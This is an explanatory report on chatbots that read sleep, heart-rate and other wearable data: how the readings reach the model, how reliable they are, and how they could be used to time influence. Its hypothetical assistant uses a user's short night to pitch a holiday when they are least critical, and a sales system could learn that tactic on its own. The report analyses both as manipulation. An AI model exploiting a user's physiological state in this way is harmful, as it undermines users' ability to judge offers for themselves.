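# Chatbots with access to wearable and health data: what they can sense, how it could be used to influence people, and what limits apply

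## What a chatbot can learn about a user's body, and why timing matters

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue the text they are given. Since January 2026, general-purpose chatbots have been able to fetch sleep, heart-rate and activity records from consumer health platforms with the user's permission. Most of these records come from watches, rings and wristbands that people wear day and night. Together they give a rough picture of the wearer's physiological state, meaning the body's condition at a given time, such as whether the wearer is short of sleep, stressed or physically worked up. An assistant with this information can suit its advice to the user's condition that day, but it could also time its suggestions for when the user is least likely to argue.

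### What the devices measure and what they calculate

Nearly every wearable has a light sensor and a motion sensor. The light sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels under the skin and changes the reflection, so the peaks in the signal mark the pulse. Devices usually use green light to measure heart rate, and red and infrared light to measure oxygen in the blood (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*). The motion sensor, an accelerometer, measures movement of the wrist or finger, which the device uses to count steps and detect stillness.

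Some devices also have a skin thermometer. According to *Wearable technologies for health research*, manufacturers use it mainly to look for departures from the wearer's usual range, which can point to illness or ovulation. Fewer devices measure skin conductance, by passing a tiny current through the skin. Sweat makes skin conduct better, and the sweat glands of the palms and soles respond to the sympathetic nervous system, the branch that prepares the body for effort. The wrist has fewer of these glands than the fingertips or palm, so it is a less suitable place to measure.

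Most of what the wearer sees on the screen is a calculation from these signals. Heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between successive heartbeats, is a fairly simple one. Suppose four successive gaps between beats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The average gap is 820 milliseconds, a pulse of about 73 beats a minute. Neighbouring gaps differ by 50, 60 and 50 milliseconds, and a common HRV measure squares those differences, averages the squares and takes the square root:

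√((50² + 60² + 50²) / 3) ≈ 54 milliseconds

Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* that when sympathetic activity rises, the heart typically speeds up and the gaps between beats become more even, so HRV falls. When the calming, parasympathetic branch dominates, the heart slows and HRV rises. Low HRV is therefore a rough sign of stress or poor recovery. An optical watch times pulses arriving at the wrist, not the heart's electrical beats. Lepley and colleagues recommend using its HRV figure to follow one person's trend, especially at rest or asleep, rather than to replace a clinical recording.

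Estimating sleep stages involves more guesswork. A sleep laboratory records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. A watch records none of these, so its software infers the stages from stillness, heart rate and changes in HRV. As a result, it tends to count a person who lies awake without moving as asleep.

Readiness and stress scores are even further removed from what the sensor measures. A readiness score (some brands call it recovery) combines overnight resting heart rate, HRV, sleep duration and recent activity into a single number, typically by comparing each measurement with the wearer's usual value, or personal baseline. Manufacturers don't disclose the weights. Lepley and colleagues point out that similar nights can therefore produce different scores on different devices, and that there is no reference standard to check the scores against. Stress scores differ in type as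 well as formula. For example, the score from the smart ring used in *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a count of the minutes of the day that the ring's software classed as high stress or high recovery. A chatbot that receives "readiness 49" has received a manufacturer's summary of a night, though the number looks as reliable as a pulse reading.

### Stress, fatigue and arousal

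The word "stress" can mean a cause or an effect. *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress* quotes an international standard on mental workload that defines mental stress as the sum of outside influences on a person's mind, and mental strain as their immediate effect within that person, which depends on the person's current condition. On a watch, and in most conversation, "stress" means the effect. A watch detects only the bodily part of that effect and can't detect the cause, such as a deadline or a quarrel. Shimgekar and colleagues note that bodily and felt stress responses correspond only weakly, so someone with a high score may feel fine.

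Fatigue has no agreed definition. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* reports that researchers have yet to settle on standard terms, and describes fatigue as having felt, behavioural and bodily aspects. Martin, Rouas and colleagues (2021) offer a workable definition in *How to Design a Relevant Corpus for Sleepiness Detection Through Voice?*, where they describe fatigue as a progressive exhaustion of mental and physical capacities that goes with effort. They separate it from sleepiness, which is a person's position between waking and sleep. Someone who has spent eight hours on a tax return is fatigued but may be unable to nap, while someone who slept badly can be sleepy at three in the afternoon after doing nothing all day. Lost sleep can bring on both, but a sleep tracker would miss fatigue caused by effort alone.

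Arousal is the degree of bodily activation, from drowsy to highly alert. *When arousal meets cognitive load* distinguishes it from whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, describes a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that measured her skin conductance on the evening she gave a talk. Her skin conductance fell while she paced, rose while she made repetitive movements, and peaked during the talk. It stayed high afterwards while she dealt with faulty audio-visual equipment. Nobody could tell from the trace alone whether she was frightened or enjoying herself on stage.

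Fatigue, arousal and stress often occur in different combinations. A nurse at the end of a night shift can be fatigued but highly aroused when an alarm goes off. A person on a roller coaster is aroused but not stressed in a way that calls for help. Someone who has worried about money for a long time can be stressed and half asleep. These states may affect judgement in different ways, if they affect it at all, so a system that combines them into one score will often respond to the wrong one.

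Affective computing is the study of computers that infer or respond to emotion and related bodily states. It grew out of the work of Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who defined it in 1995 as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion".

### Three routes into the model's input

A language model has no senses. It produces each reply from the text, and in some systems the audio or images, that other software gives it. It may have learned in training how short sleep affects people, but the fact that a particular user slept four hours last night has no effect on the reply unless something puts it into the input. Shimgekar and colleagues make the same point about existing support chatbots, which have only what the user types.

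Their own system supplied the missing step by describing the ring's data to the model in words. The ring produced roughly 160 figures a day for each participant, which the model never received directly. A simple rule-based program compared each figure from the day before a session with the average of that person's earlier days. It wrote one plain sentence per figure, giving the direction and size of the change, or calling it stable if it was under 5 per cent. The software then put these sentences, with a short interpretation, in a hidden message that accompanied the user's words. A comparison group talked to the same model without the ring sentences. The chatbot with the sentences brought up physical activity in 71.8 per cent of sessions and suggested body-related coping skills more often than the one without them (14.5 per cent against 5.7).

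Information about a user's body can reach a chatbot by three routes. One is connected health data, meaning readings and records that the chatbot can fetch from a health platform, device maker or medical provider once the user turns on access. These data tend to be coarse in time. Shimgekar and colleagues note that their ring computed most of its summaries once a day, so the figures showed differences between days but not changes from minute to minute.

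Voice is another source of information about the body. Speaking requires planning what to say and which words to use, then muscular work to breathe, voice and articulate them. Martin and colleagues assume that a condition that disturbs either the planning or the muscular work can leave traces in the sound. A chatbot can use those traces only if some part of its system processes the audio. An app that transcribes speech first discards pitch and pace, so the model receives only the words and perhaps a few hesitations.

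The last way a chatbot can learn about a user's body is from what they write and how they type. A user may say they have been up since three. Less directly, their messages may suggest tiredness by getting shorter or more careless, or by arriving when most people are in bed. A model ordinarily receives only the finished message, so the app would have to record typing rhythm, the pattern of pauses between keystrokes, and pass it on.

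Any estimate of a person's condition from such indirect signs is a state inference, and some of these inferences are much less reliable than others. A chatbot needs no wearable or health permission to pick up voice and wording, so a person who refuses to connect a watch still supplies both by using it. Connected data might show that a user is having a bad day, while a thick voice or a string of typing errors might suggest that the worst part of the day is happening during the conversation.

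### One short night, two uses

State-timed influence means using an estimate of someone's current state to choose when or how to try to change their beliefs or behaviour. For example, an assistant might know from a user's watch that they slept four hours. That evening, the user asks for help answering a job offer from another city. The assistant mentions the short night, asks whether the employer can wait until tomorrow, and offers to set out the main considerations by then.

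Now suppose the company behind the assistant also sells holidays. The assistant has had an expensive package to offer since Monday, and it presents the package this evening because the user slept four hours. The same reading determines the timing in both cases. The assistant could also use the reading to offer fewer options or soften its tone, without changing the timing. Shimgekar and colleagues observe that earlier stress-support systems mostly used sensor data to decide when to step in, whereas theirs used it to shape what the chatbot said.

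Postponing the job decision is support, if support means helping users towards an aim they already have, by means they would accept if they saw how those means work. Most published designs for health chatbots are at least meant to provide this kind of help. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a research framework from Google, gives an example in which a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The reply cites a deep-sleep share of 12.7 per cent and an average readiness score of 48.9, describes the two as probably related, and includes a question about bedtime habits. Users may well like this. In the four-week study by Shimgekar and colleagues, 44.4 per cent of the participants whose chatbot had ring data praised its personalisation, compared with 14.3 per cent of the others. Perceived stress also fell more in the ring-data group,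 by 14.2 per cent compared with 3.6 per cent, but the study had 60 participants and no random assignment, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Persuasion is the broader term for trying to change what someone believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses it to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. An assistant could sell the holiday this way by giving the price and the case for going, admitting that its maker profits from the sale, and not timing the offer according to how the user's night had gone. This would not be support, because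 the aim would still be the seller's, but the user would be able to judge the offer for themselves.

*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a definition of manipulation as influence that is intentional and covert, and that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The holiday offer after the short night fits this definition closely. Sleeping four hours is no reason to buy the holiday, and the chatbot uses the figure only to choose an evening when the user will look at the offer less carefully. With the job offer, the short night is itself a reason to wait. The user can weigh that reason and reject it, perhaps because they have been thinking about the move for weeks and want to answer tonight.

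This suggests a rough check: imagining the assistant explaining its timing aloud. "You slept badly, so perhaps leave this until morning" would work just as well if said openly, but "You slept badly, so here is a holiday" would probably put the user off buying. The check relies on concealment as a sign of manipulation, as many accounts do; *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) regards manipulation as most dangerous when its targets do not fully realise how or why their judgement is changing. Yet concealment is an imperfect guide. An advertisement that reads "Rough night? Treat yourself" openly exploits tiredness. An assistant that held back the employer's email until morning without saying so would be hiding something for the user's own good, and many users would be furious to find out.

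The other popular test, whether an influence bypasses a person's rational judgement, also has counterexamples. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) accepts that guilt-tripping someone into a donation bypasses deliberation and is manipulative. But peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass deliberation, and people often believe a trusted source without conscious reasoning or being manipulated. Some cases will therefore be disputed, such as a discount for a sleep aid that arrives after a bad night. The bad night is a real reason to be interested in the product, but also a weakness that the seller can exploit.

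These categories don't determine whether the user ends up better off. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that rational persuasion can respect a person's autonomy and still do harm. Well-meant support can do harm too, since the employer might withdraw the job overnight. The holiday might be the best the user ever had, but the objection to selling it that way is about how the user came to buy it. How well the tactic works is an empirical question, because it depends on the sleep figure being roughly right and on tired people really being easier to sell to.

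Intention is harder to identify when software makes the choices. A sales system that uses sleep data and adjusts its offers according to what sells could start timing them for when users have slept badly, without any employee planning it. On a strict reading of the definition, this would not be manipulation because nobody intended it, even though the user would get the same offer on the same evening as if someone had.

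## How readings from a watch or ring reach a chatbot's reply

Suppose the user in the job-offer example wears an Oura ring, carries an iPhone and uses ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the US company OpenAI. They go to bed at two, lie still for twenty minutes before falling asleep, and get up at ten past six. At nine that evening they ask ChatGPT for help with the letter. For that short night to affect the reply, a record of it has to pass from the ring to Oura's app, then to Apple's health software on the phone, then to OpenAI's servers, and finally into the text that the model receives.

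### From the finger to the phone

The ring records reflected light and movement all night. The maker's software reduces these measurements to a bedtime, a waking time, a series of sleep stages and a few averages, and passes on only this summary. Because the software can mistake lying still for sleep, the summary may list four hours and ten minutes of sleep when the user actually slept for three hours and fifty minutes. It does not mark the first twenty minutes as doubtful.

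A ring has no internet connection, so it stores the night's readings until it connects to the phone and the app collects them. The app then has to pass them to a health data hub, phone software that gathers readings from many devices and shares them with other apps if the owner permits it. The hub is Apple Health on iPhones and Google's Health Connect on Android phones.

ChatGPT gets its wearable data from these hubs. *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, tells people with an Oura ring, a WHOOP wristband or a Garmin watch to make sure that the device's app shares its data with the hub. An earlier version of the page told Oura owners with iPhones to turn on the Apple Health connection in the Oura app's settings. The user must also let ChatGPT read from the hub, and can choose which categories to share, such as sleep but not workouts. If either connection is off, the data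 doesn't reach ChatGPT, and the user may find out only when ChatGPT can't answer a question about last night.

A device maker's own scores often don't pass through the hub. When OpenAI opened the feature to US users in July, its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warned that "some proprietary scores may not transfer". OpenAI gives the example of a sleep score, which an app may not share or which may come out differently in ChatGPT. The company doesn't explain why, but much of the reason is the design of the hubs. Each hub has a fixed list of record types, such as sleep stages, steps and heart rate, so that any app can read what another has written. A readiness score that one manufacturer invented isn't on the list. Makers may also be reluctant to share a number that brings people back to their own apps.

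Even a measurement with a place on the list can change its meaning on the way. Apple Health stores heart rate variability as the standard deviation of the gaps between beats, while Health Connect stores the measure worked out earlier, which uses the differences between neighbouring gaps. For the same four gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the standard deviation is:

√((20² + 30² + 30² + 20²) / 3) ≈ 29 milliseconds

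The other method gave 54. Both figures are correct, but someone who switches from an iPhone to an Android phone could suddenly seem far more relaxed if the software compared the new figures with the old baseline.

So a chatbot that reads from a hub will probably receive how long the user slept and perhaps a resting heart rate, but not the "readiness 49" shown in the user's app. Losing the score is only a partial loss because nobody can check how good such scores are. But the conversation can get confusing if the user asks why their readiness was so low and the chatbot never received the number.

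### From the phone to the reply

Once the user connects the hub, the phone starts copying the permitted records to OpenAI. OpenAI says the first transfer may take a few minutes, or longer for a large history, and some data may keep arriving in the background afterwards. It doesn't say how often later updates happen. The company keeps a copy, since it promises to delete the synced data within 30 days if the user disconnects the source.

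ChatGPT can copy data from Apple Health or Health Connect but can't write anything back. If the user says, "I was lying awake until twenty past two", ChatGPT can take that into account in the conversation, but the hub's figure will still be four hours and ten minutes.

Software has to fetch the record from OpenAI's servers before the model can use it. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may use connected data when it is relevant and the user's settings allow it. Its examples include explaining recent laboratory results, looking at sleep trends and finding a restaurant that suits an allergy. To make sure ChatGPT uses the data, a user can type "@Health" in the message. The help page has an entry on why ChatGPT didn't use someone's data, so ChatGPT evidently doesn't always use data that users expect it to. A letter about a job in another city isn't obviously a health matter, so ChatGPT might write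 the reply without fetching the night's data.

If the chatbot does fetch the night's record, the system still has to select how much of it to put into the model's input and in what form. OpenAI has published little about this step. The software could supply a table of the past month, or one sentence such as "slept 4 hours 10 minutes, 42 per cent below the usual 7 hours 10 minutes". The sentence is easier for a model to use, but it leaves out how much the user's sleep normally varies, and a 42 per cent drop means much less for a shift worker with irregular nights. Shimgekar and colleagues used sentences of this kind in their stress-support chatbot, and could describe the conversion exactly because they had built it. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see the input behind a reply.

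The reply can be ordinary advice. In an image accompanying the July launch, OpenAI showed ChatGPT recommending a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner because of the user's recent activity and a missed workout. Advice like this needs only a rough record. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now make sense of all that health and fitness data* suggests asking which days of the week have been easiest for a longer walk, or whether active days go with longer sleep, but warns against treating such a pattern as proof of a cause.

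Whatever ChatGPT says about the night then becomes part of the conversation. If the user disconnects Apple Health, OpenAI deletes the copied readings, but the chat that mentions them remains until the user deletes it. Conversations can also produce memories, short notes that ChatGPT keeps to personalise later chats. OpenAI says it doesn't create memories directly from synced data. But if a user discusses a bad week of sleep, ChatGPT may still save a note that they want to sleep better, and could use that note months later without fetching any readings.

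### From a separate space to every conversation

When ChatGPT first gained access to these records, on 7 January 2026, OpenAI kept them in a separate space with its own chats, files and memories, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). ChatGPT could bring information from ordinary chats into that space, such as a recent house move, but could not take health information out. The user in the example could therefore have asked about the short night inside the Health space, but ChatGPT could not have looked it up while helping with the letter in an ordinary chat.

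OpenAI dropped this separation for the general launch on 23 July. Since then, ChatGPT has been able to use connected data in any conversation if the user permits it. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70 per cent of health-related conversations among people with early access had taken place outside the dedicated space. It concluded that moving there was an unnecessary step, and noted that health matters often come up during other tasks, such as planning meals.

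That is a fair argument about convenience, but OpenAI concluded more from the figure than it supports. The company did the count itself, among a small group of early users. The figure shows where people asked health questions, but not whether they wanted their sleep records available in those conversations. Some may have stayed outside the space because they preferred to ask without those records. People who used the early version can still find their old chats in a project with separate memory, and anyone can set up a similar project for health conversations.

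In January, ChatGPT could use the sleep record mainly in conversations about the user's health. Since July, it has also been able to use the record when the user is discussing a job, a quarrel or a holiday, if the settings allow it and ChatGPT judges the record relevant. This matters for influence because people make most of their decisions in conversations unrelated to health.

Availability and data sources also changed. The January test was open to some users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, though medical records and some apps worked only in the United States. The July version was open only to US users. In January, people could directly connect the food-logging app MyFitnessPal and services such as Peloton and Weight Watchers. By late 2026, the direct sources were the two hubs, supported US medical providers, the primary-care company One Medical and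 the blood-testing company Function Health. OpenAI now tells MyFitnessPal users to connect through a hub, like owners of rings and watches.

From 28 September, users could tap a chart or a record to get an explanation without typing a question, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Android support came in November, when OpenAI added Health Connect. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reported that the Android version was arriving gradually and, like the iPhone version, was only for adults in the United States.

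It isn't clear how many people have connected health data to a chatbot. OpenAI said in January that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and in July that more than 300 million did. Those figures include everyone who asks, whether or not they share readings from a device.

### When the chatbot writes first

In the systems described so far, the user starts the conversation and the chatbot can only answer, so it has little control over timing. If the user sleeps too little and doesn't open the app the next evening, the chatbot can't exploit their tiredness that evening.

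ChatGPT began to move past that limit before it had any wearable data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (September 2025) announced a feature that did research on its own and delivered personal updates based on past chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. OpenAI says ChatGPT's health feature may now also provide "proactive updates", for example when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in data from Apple Health or Health Connect.

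To detect a trend, software has to examine the record in the background. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens or how large a change must be to count. One bad night is unlikely to be a trend under any sensible definition, but two weeks of increasingly short sleep might be. An update about the decline could help someone who hasn't noticed it, but a loosely worn ring could cause a false update and worry the user needlessly.

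OpenAI's dots, introduced on 29 September 2026, go further than answering questions. They are agents, programs that carry out tasks through other apps, and they keep working between conversations. CNA's *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in enterprise AI push* describes them mainly as office assistants that might update a sales proposal when a customer's needs change. Dots also help choose when to contact people. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 dots 智能助理* (2026) reports that a dot can go through what came in overnight and alert its owner to anything urgent before the working day begins.

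A month later OpenAI started letting dots send text messages, in a trial for US subscribers to Pro, its most expensive personal plan. A dot can text only its owner, and OpenAI says the dot will send texts unprompted "with updates that may be relevant for you". The messages pass through an outside company, Linq. A text is harder to overlook than a notice inside an app, and it arrives among messages from friends and family.

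Dots gained access to health data in the November expansion. *ChatGPT Health يصل إلى أندرويد والكمبيوتر.. إليك أبرز المزايا والقيود*, from the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad, dates the expansion to OpenAI's release notes of 19 November and gives two examples of what a dot can now do, both of which are support in the sense used earlier. A dot can suggest another time for a workout that clashes with a meeting, and it can remind its owner about preventive care based on their medical records.

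OpenAI also limits what a dot can do unasked. According to IT之家, while a dot looks for ways to help in the background, its tools can't send messages, change the content of apps or control a browser. Dots do text their owners, so the ban on messages presumably covers only those sent to other people through connected apps. These limits protect the user from an agent that acts in their name without asking, but do much less to stop it from choosing an opportune moment to message the user.

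A dot with access to Health would have last night's sleep data and a way to reach the user this evening, which the holiday seller needed in the earlier example. OpenAI has described no such use and says it doesn't use synced health data to target advertising. Even before the November expansion, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT could provide an unprompted update about a new trend in Apple Health data. A dot can also keep working on a task between conversations and, in the trial, text the user.

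### Claude and the device makers' own assistants

Anthropic, another US company, connected its chatbot Claude to health data in the same month as OpenAI. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health in the US* reported that US subscribers to Claude's paid Pro and Max plans could opt in to sharing movement, sleep and activity data from Apple Health. Anthropic's trial also covered Health Connect on Android. Claude can use health data much as ChatGPT does, to summarise a medical history, explain test results, find patterns in fitness measurements and prepare questions for a doctor. Because Claude gets its readings through the same hubs, it lacks the same scores and also has to wait for the maker's app.

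| Assistant | Sources of health data | Where | Can it write first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Apple Health, medical records, Function Health, MyFitnessPal and other apps | Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK; medical records in the US only | Not among the features announced at launch |
| Health in ChatGPT, late 2026 | Apple Health, Health Connect, US medical providers, One Medical, Function Health | US | Yes, for example about new records or trends |
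| Health in ChatGPT with a dot, late 2026 | The same | US, Pro subscribers | Yes, with text messages on trial |
| Claude, January 2026 trial | Apple Health, Health Connect, Function Health and the records service HealthEx | US, Pro and Max subscribers | Not among the features MacRumors lists |

Oura and WHOOP put assistants in their own apps, and Google has built a health coach on its Gemini models for people who use its trackers. These assistants can skip the hub and work from the maker's database, which holds the readiness score and the measurements behind it, so they don't have to wait for a second company to copy the record. If a user asks why their score was 49, the assistant at least has access to the score and the software that produced it.

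An assistant from the wearable's maker may have an excellent record of the user's night but no information about a job offer that arrived on Monday. ChatGPT's record of the night is poorer, but it may also have the user's calendar, their email and a year of conversations about wanting to leave their present job. Someone trying to influence whether the user takes the offer would often find these more useful than a better estimate of deep sleep.

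### Last night or this minute

By nine in the evening, the record of a night's sleep that ended at 6:10 a.m. is nearly fifteen hours old. The user may have napped for two hours since waking. If the ring missed the nap, or the app hasn't passed it on yet, ChatGPT will give the user advice meant for a tired person, even though they are no longer especially tired.

A daily summary lets a system compare today with the past month and infer that the user is probably short of sleep, but it contains nothing about the conversation in progress. If the user's heart starts to pound when they read an employer's deadline, the summary doesn't change.

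Hubs can also store readings with the time attached. A heart rate for every minute would come to 1,440 figures a day, compared with one for resting heart rate. With these, a chatbot could find that the user's pulse was high at three in the afternoon and connect this with a meeting in the calendar. The readings still describe the past, and how recent they are depends on when each app last passed its data on.

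A live stream would require the watch to measure continuously, the phone to forward each reading within seconds, and the chatbot's software to add the latest reading to the model's input with every message. OpenAI describes synced records and trends, but no such stream. Even with a live stream, a language model does nothing between messages, so a sudden rise in the user's pulse would have no effect until they next wrote something, unless separate software was monitoring the stream and prompted the model to respond.

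A system with a live stream of readings could link a user's reaction to a particular sentence. If the user's pulse rose by twelve beats a minute just after the system mentioned a deadline, the system could try gentler wording and check whether the pulse came down. But the same rise could come from getting up to fetch a laptop. Heart rate variability would be slower to show a reaction because a usable figure normally takes a few minutes of heartbeats, and the conversation may have moved to another topic by then.

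A chatbot would need a live stream of readings to choose a sentence by the user's reaction, but a daily summary would be enough to choose an evening for a sales pitch. The holiday seller needed to know only that the user had slept for four hours, which a daily summary includes. The products on sale in late 2026 could therefore support this cruder way of timing influence to a user's state, provided that the record had arrived and was roughly right.

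Chatbots also receive the conversation itself, which is more recent than any reading from a ring. OpenAI says Health works with ChatGPT's Voice mode, in which the user talks aloud. Someone who discusses the job offer that way could be supplying a fifteen-hour-old sleep record and the sound of their voice in the same exchange.

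## What a model can conclude from the readings, and how often it is wrong

Suppose the record of the user's short night also includes a resting pulse of 63 beats a minute. Many healthy adults have a pulse of 63, so the software can't conclude much about this user from that number alone. It has to compare the number with the user's other nights, decide whether the difference is worth mentioning, and describe it. It may then tell the user "your body is under stress", which goes well beyond what the ring measured.

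### From heartbeats to a reading

Pulse and heart rate variability come from the same gaps between heartbeats, but a timing error damages HRV far more. The usual measure of the differences between neighbouring gaps is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For n gaps, RR₁ to RRₙ, the formula is:

RMSSD = √( [(RR₂ − RR₁)² + (RR₃ − RR₂)² + … + (RRₙ − RRₙ₋₁)²] / (n − 1) )

The earlier example, with gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, gave an RMSSD of 54 milliseconds. If the wearer moves and the watch registers the pulse between the second and third gaps 60 milliseconds late, the gaps become 800, 910, 730 and 840. Their average is still 820, so the pulse is still 73 beats a minute. But the differences between successive gaps are now 110, 180 and 110, and RMSSD rises to 137 milliseconds. High HRV normally goes with rest, so the movement makes the wearer seem more relaxed.

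A real recording contains hundreds of beats, and software tries to discard the implausible ones, so a single error matters less than in this example. But *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*, a pilot study that used a Garmin wristband, acknowledges that a chest-worn electrocardiogram measures HRV more accurately. Errors in HRV can also affect scores based on it. *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes* explains that Garmin's stress level is based on HRV and was updated every three minutes in that study.

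### Comparing the reading with the user's usual

To judge whether a pulse of 63 is high for this user, software can subtract the user's average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the pulse varies from night to night:

z = (today's value − personal average) / standard deviation

If the user's average is 58 and the standard deviation is 2.5, then z = (63 − 58) / 2.5 = 2. If the nightly values follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of nights, or roughly eight a year, will be at least this high even if nothing in particular has happened to the user.

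When something has raised the overnight pulse, the cause may not be stress. Alcohol, a fever, hard exercise late in the day, a hot bedroom, a heavy meal, some medicines and the second half of the menstrual cycle can all raise it, and the formula gives 2 in every case. A logged workout points to exercise and a raised skin temperature to fever, but an ordinary watch can't detect alcohol, so the chatbot would have to ask about it or find a dinner in the user's calendar.

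Many systems use a percentage instead of the standard deviation. Shimgekar and colleagues' stress-support chatbot treats any change of 5 per cent or more as worth describing. For this user's pulse that means about three beats a minute, and on roughly a quarter of ordinary nights the pulse would differ from its average by more than that. HRV varies much more, so with an average of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10, about four nights in five would count as a change. In *SAGE*, their design for a sleep assistant, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the example of an alert when a figure differs from its seven-day average by more than 30 per cent. Four hours of sleep would usually set off that alert, but the user's resting pulse would have to reach 76, and by then they would probably know they were ill.

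The choice of nights for the baseline also matters. Participants in the study by Shimgekar and colleagues had their first chat after only three days of readings. When nightly readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 beats, a three-night average is typically off by about 1.4 beats. With a seven-day average, another bad night looks normal after a week of bad sleep.

Software that checks many figures will nearly always find something unusual, so a chatbot will nearly always have a reading it can use to start a conversation about the user's body. If the software checks 160 figures a day and flags any that are more than two standard deviations from average, it will flag about seven, on average, on a day when nothing has happened.

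### How one chatbot used a ring's data

Shimgekar and colleagues' chatbot system has three layers of memory. The first stores the ring's full record, and the second stores plain sentences comparing the previous day's readings with the participant's average. For the third, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, uses those sentences and a summary of past chats to write a cautious interpretation of how the participant is doing. The same model then talks with the participant.

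The software also selects eight comparisons to put first, partly by matching keywords with what the participant has just written about a stressful event, so someone who writes about tension will tend to get readings associated with tension. Each comparison comes with a hint for the model. For heart and breathing data, the hint is to offer a calming exercise because the pattern "may reflect activation". This gives the model one explanation for a raised pulse and doesn't mention others, such as alcohol or fever.

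In the four-week study, 30 adults used this chatbot and 30 used one that remembered only past conversations. They chatted every second day, and the chatbot could recommend any of 48 exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches practical skills for handling strong emotions. The ring data affected what the chatbot talked about. Besides activity, it mentioned sleep in 68 per cent of sessions and heart rate in 45 per cent.

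One participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days. The chatbot had noted higher activity but lower recovery and heart rate variability in their ring data, and it replied that a fragile mindset made sense because their body was showing signs of stress. The participant explained that they had been travelling with their partner. The ring had measured the extra activity correctly, but the chatbot misinterpreted it.

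When the researchers read 15 of the ring-informed conversations closely, they found no statements about the body that the data didn't support. Yet 48.1 per cent of the ring users who answered the final questionnaire reported sensor or tracking problems, such as runs recorded as swimming. Another participant complained that the chatbot called their sleep bad after the ring had given it a high score. This could happen if the program compares each night with an average. Someone who sleeps 8 hours 10 minutes after a run of nights averaging 8 hours 45 minutes has slept well, but the program would report a 7 per cent decrease.

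The chatbot was instructed to trust participants over the data when the two differed, but this helps only if the participant objects. A person with no firm view of how they slept may accept what the chatbot tells them. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that physiological data can make a chatbot seem more authoritative than it is.

The effect on stress remains uncertain. The ring group's average score on a standard 40-point questionnaire fell from 23.9 to 20.5, while the other group's fell from 22.4 to 21.6. The ring group improved by an estimated 2.3 points more over 12 sessions, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less, so the difference was not statistically significant. The ring group also started higher, and high scores tend to fall back towards the average anyway. Even a significant difference wouldn't have shown that accurate readings were responsible,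 because only one group had a ring and a chatbot that talked about their body. A better comparison would include a third group whose chatbot used someone else's readings.

### Letting ordinary software do the sums

Language models are unreliable at arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so several research systems use other software for the calculations. PHIA (Merrill and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) loads a person's records into tables. The model writes a short program, perhaps to average the records from certain dates, and receives the result (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, *BALMS*, 2026). It can then write another program or give its answer.

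Google's research framework, the Personal Health Agent, splits the work among three agents. One analyses the data, one interprets the results using medical knowledge, and one coaches the user towards a goal. Heydari and colleagues added a component that selects the agents needed for each question. "Has my running got faster?" is mainly a calculation, while a question about how to sleep better may need all three.

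SAGE restricts the model further. If a user asks how much deep sleep they got, the model turns the question into a database query, the database returns the figure, and the model puts it into a sentence. If the database has no records for that night, the reply says so. Lee and colleagues tested the system on 90 questions written by a language model. It answered all the simple ones correctly, and most of those that compared two values. Some comparisons between two weeks failed because the query performed its steps in the wrong order. Some queries about "this week" included future dates. When two devices gave different values for the same period, the system combined them as if they were separate measurements. Developers can fix these faults once they know about them, but a user who receives a precise figure in a fluent sentence has little reason to suspect an error.

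Commercial systems also make mistakes with the record. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had physicians and medical students check sleep advice against the Fitbit data behind it. A system the paper calls "GPT Health" scored 4.08 out of 5 for data accuracy over 30 cases, compared with 4.98 for a much smaller model the researchers had trained for the task. The researchers were comparing their own model with one that had no special training in their format and no tools for the calculations, but the result still suggests that a chatbot can misreport figures it has been given.

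### How well sleep records match sleep

A chatbot's reply can match the tracker's record and still be wrong about how the person slept. To check a tracker, researchers have people wear it in a sleep laboratory and compare its recording with the laboratory's, segment by segment. Because people are asleep for most of the night, the overall agreement can look high even if the tracker often misses the time they spend awake.

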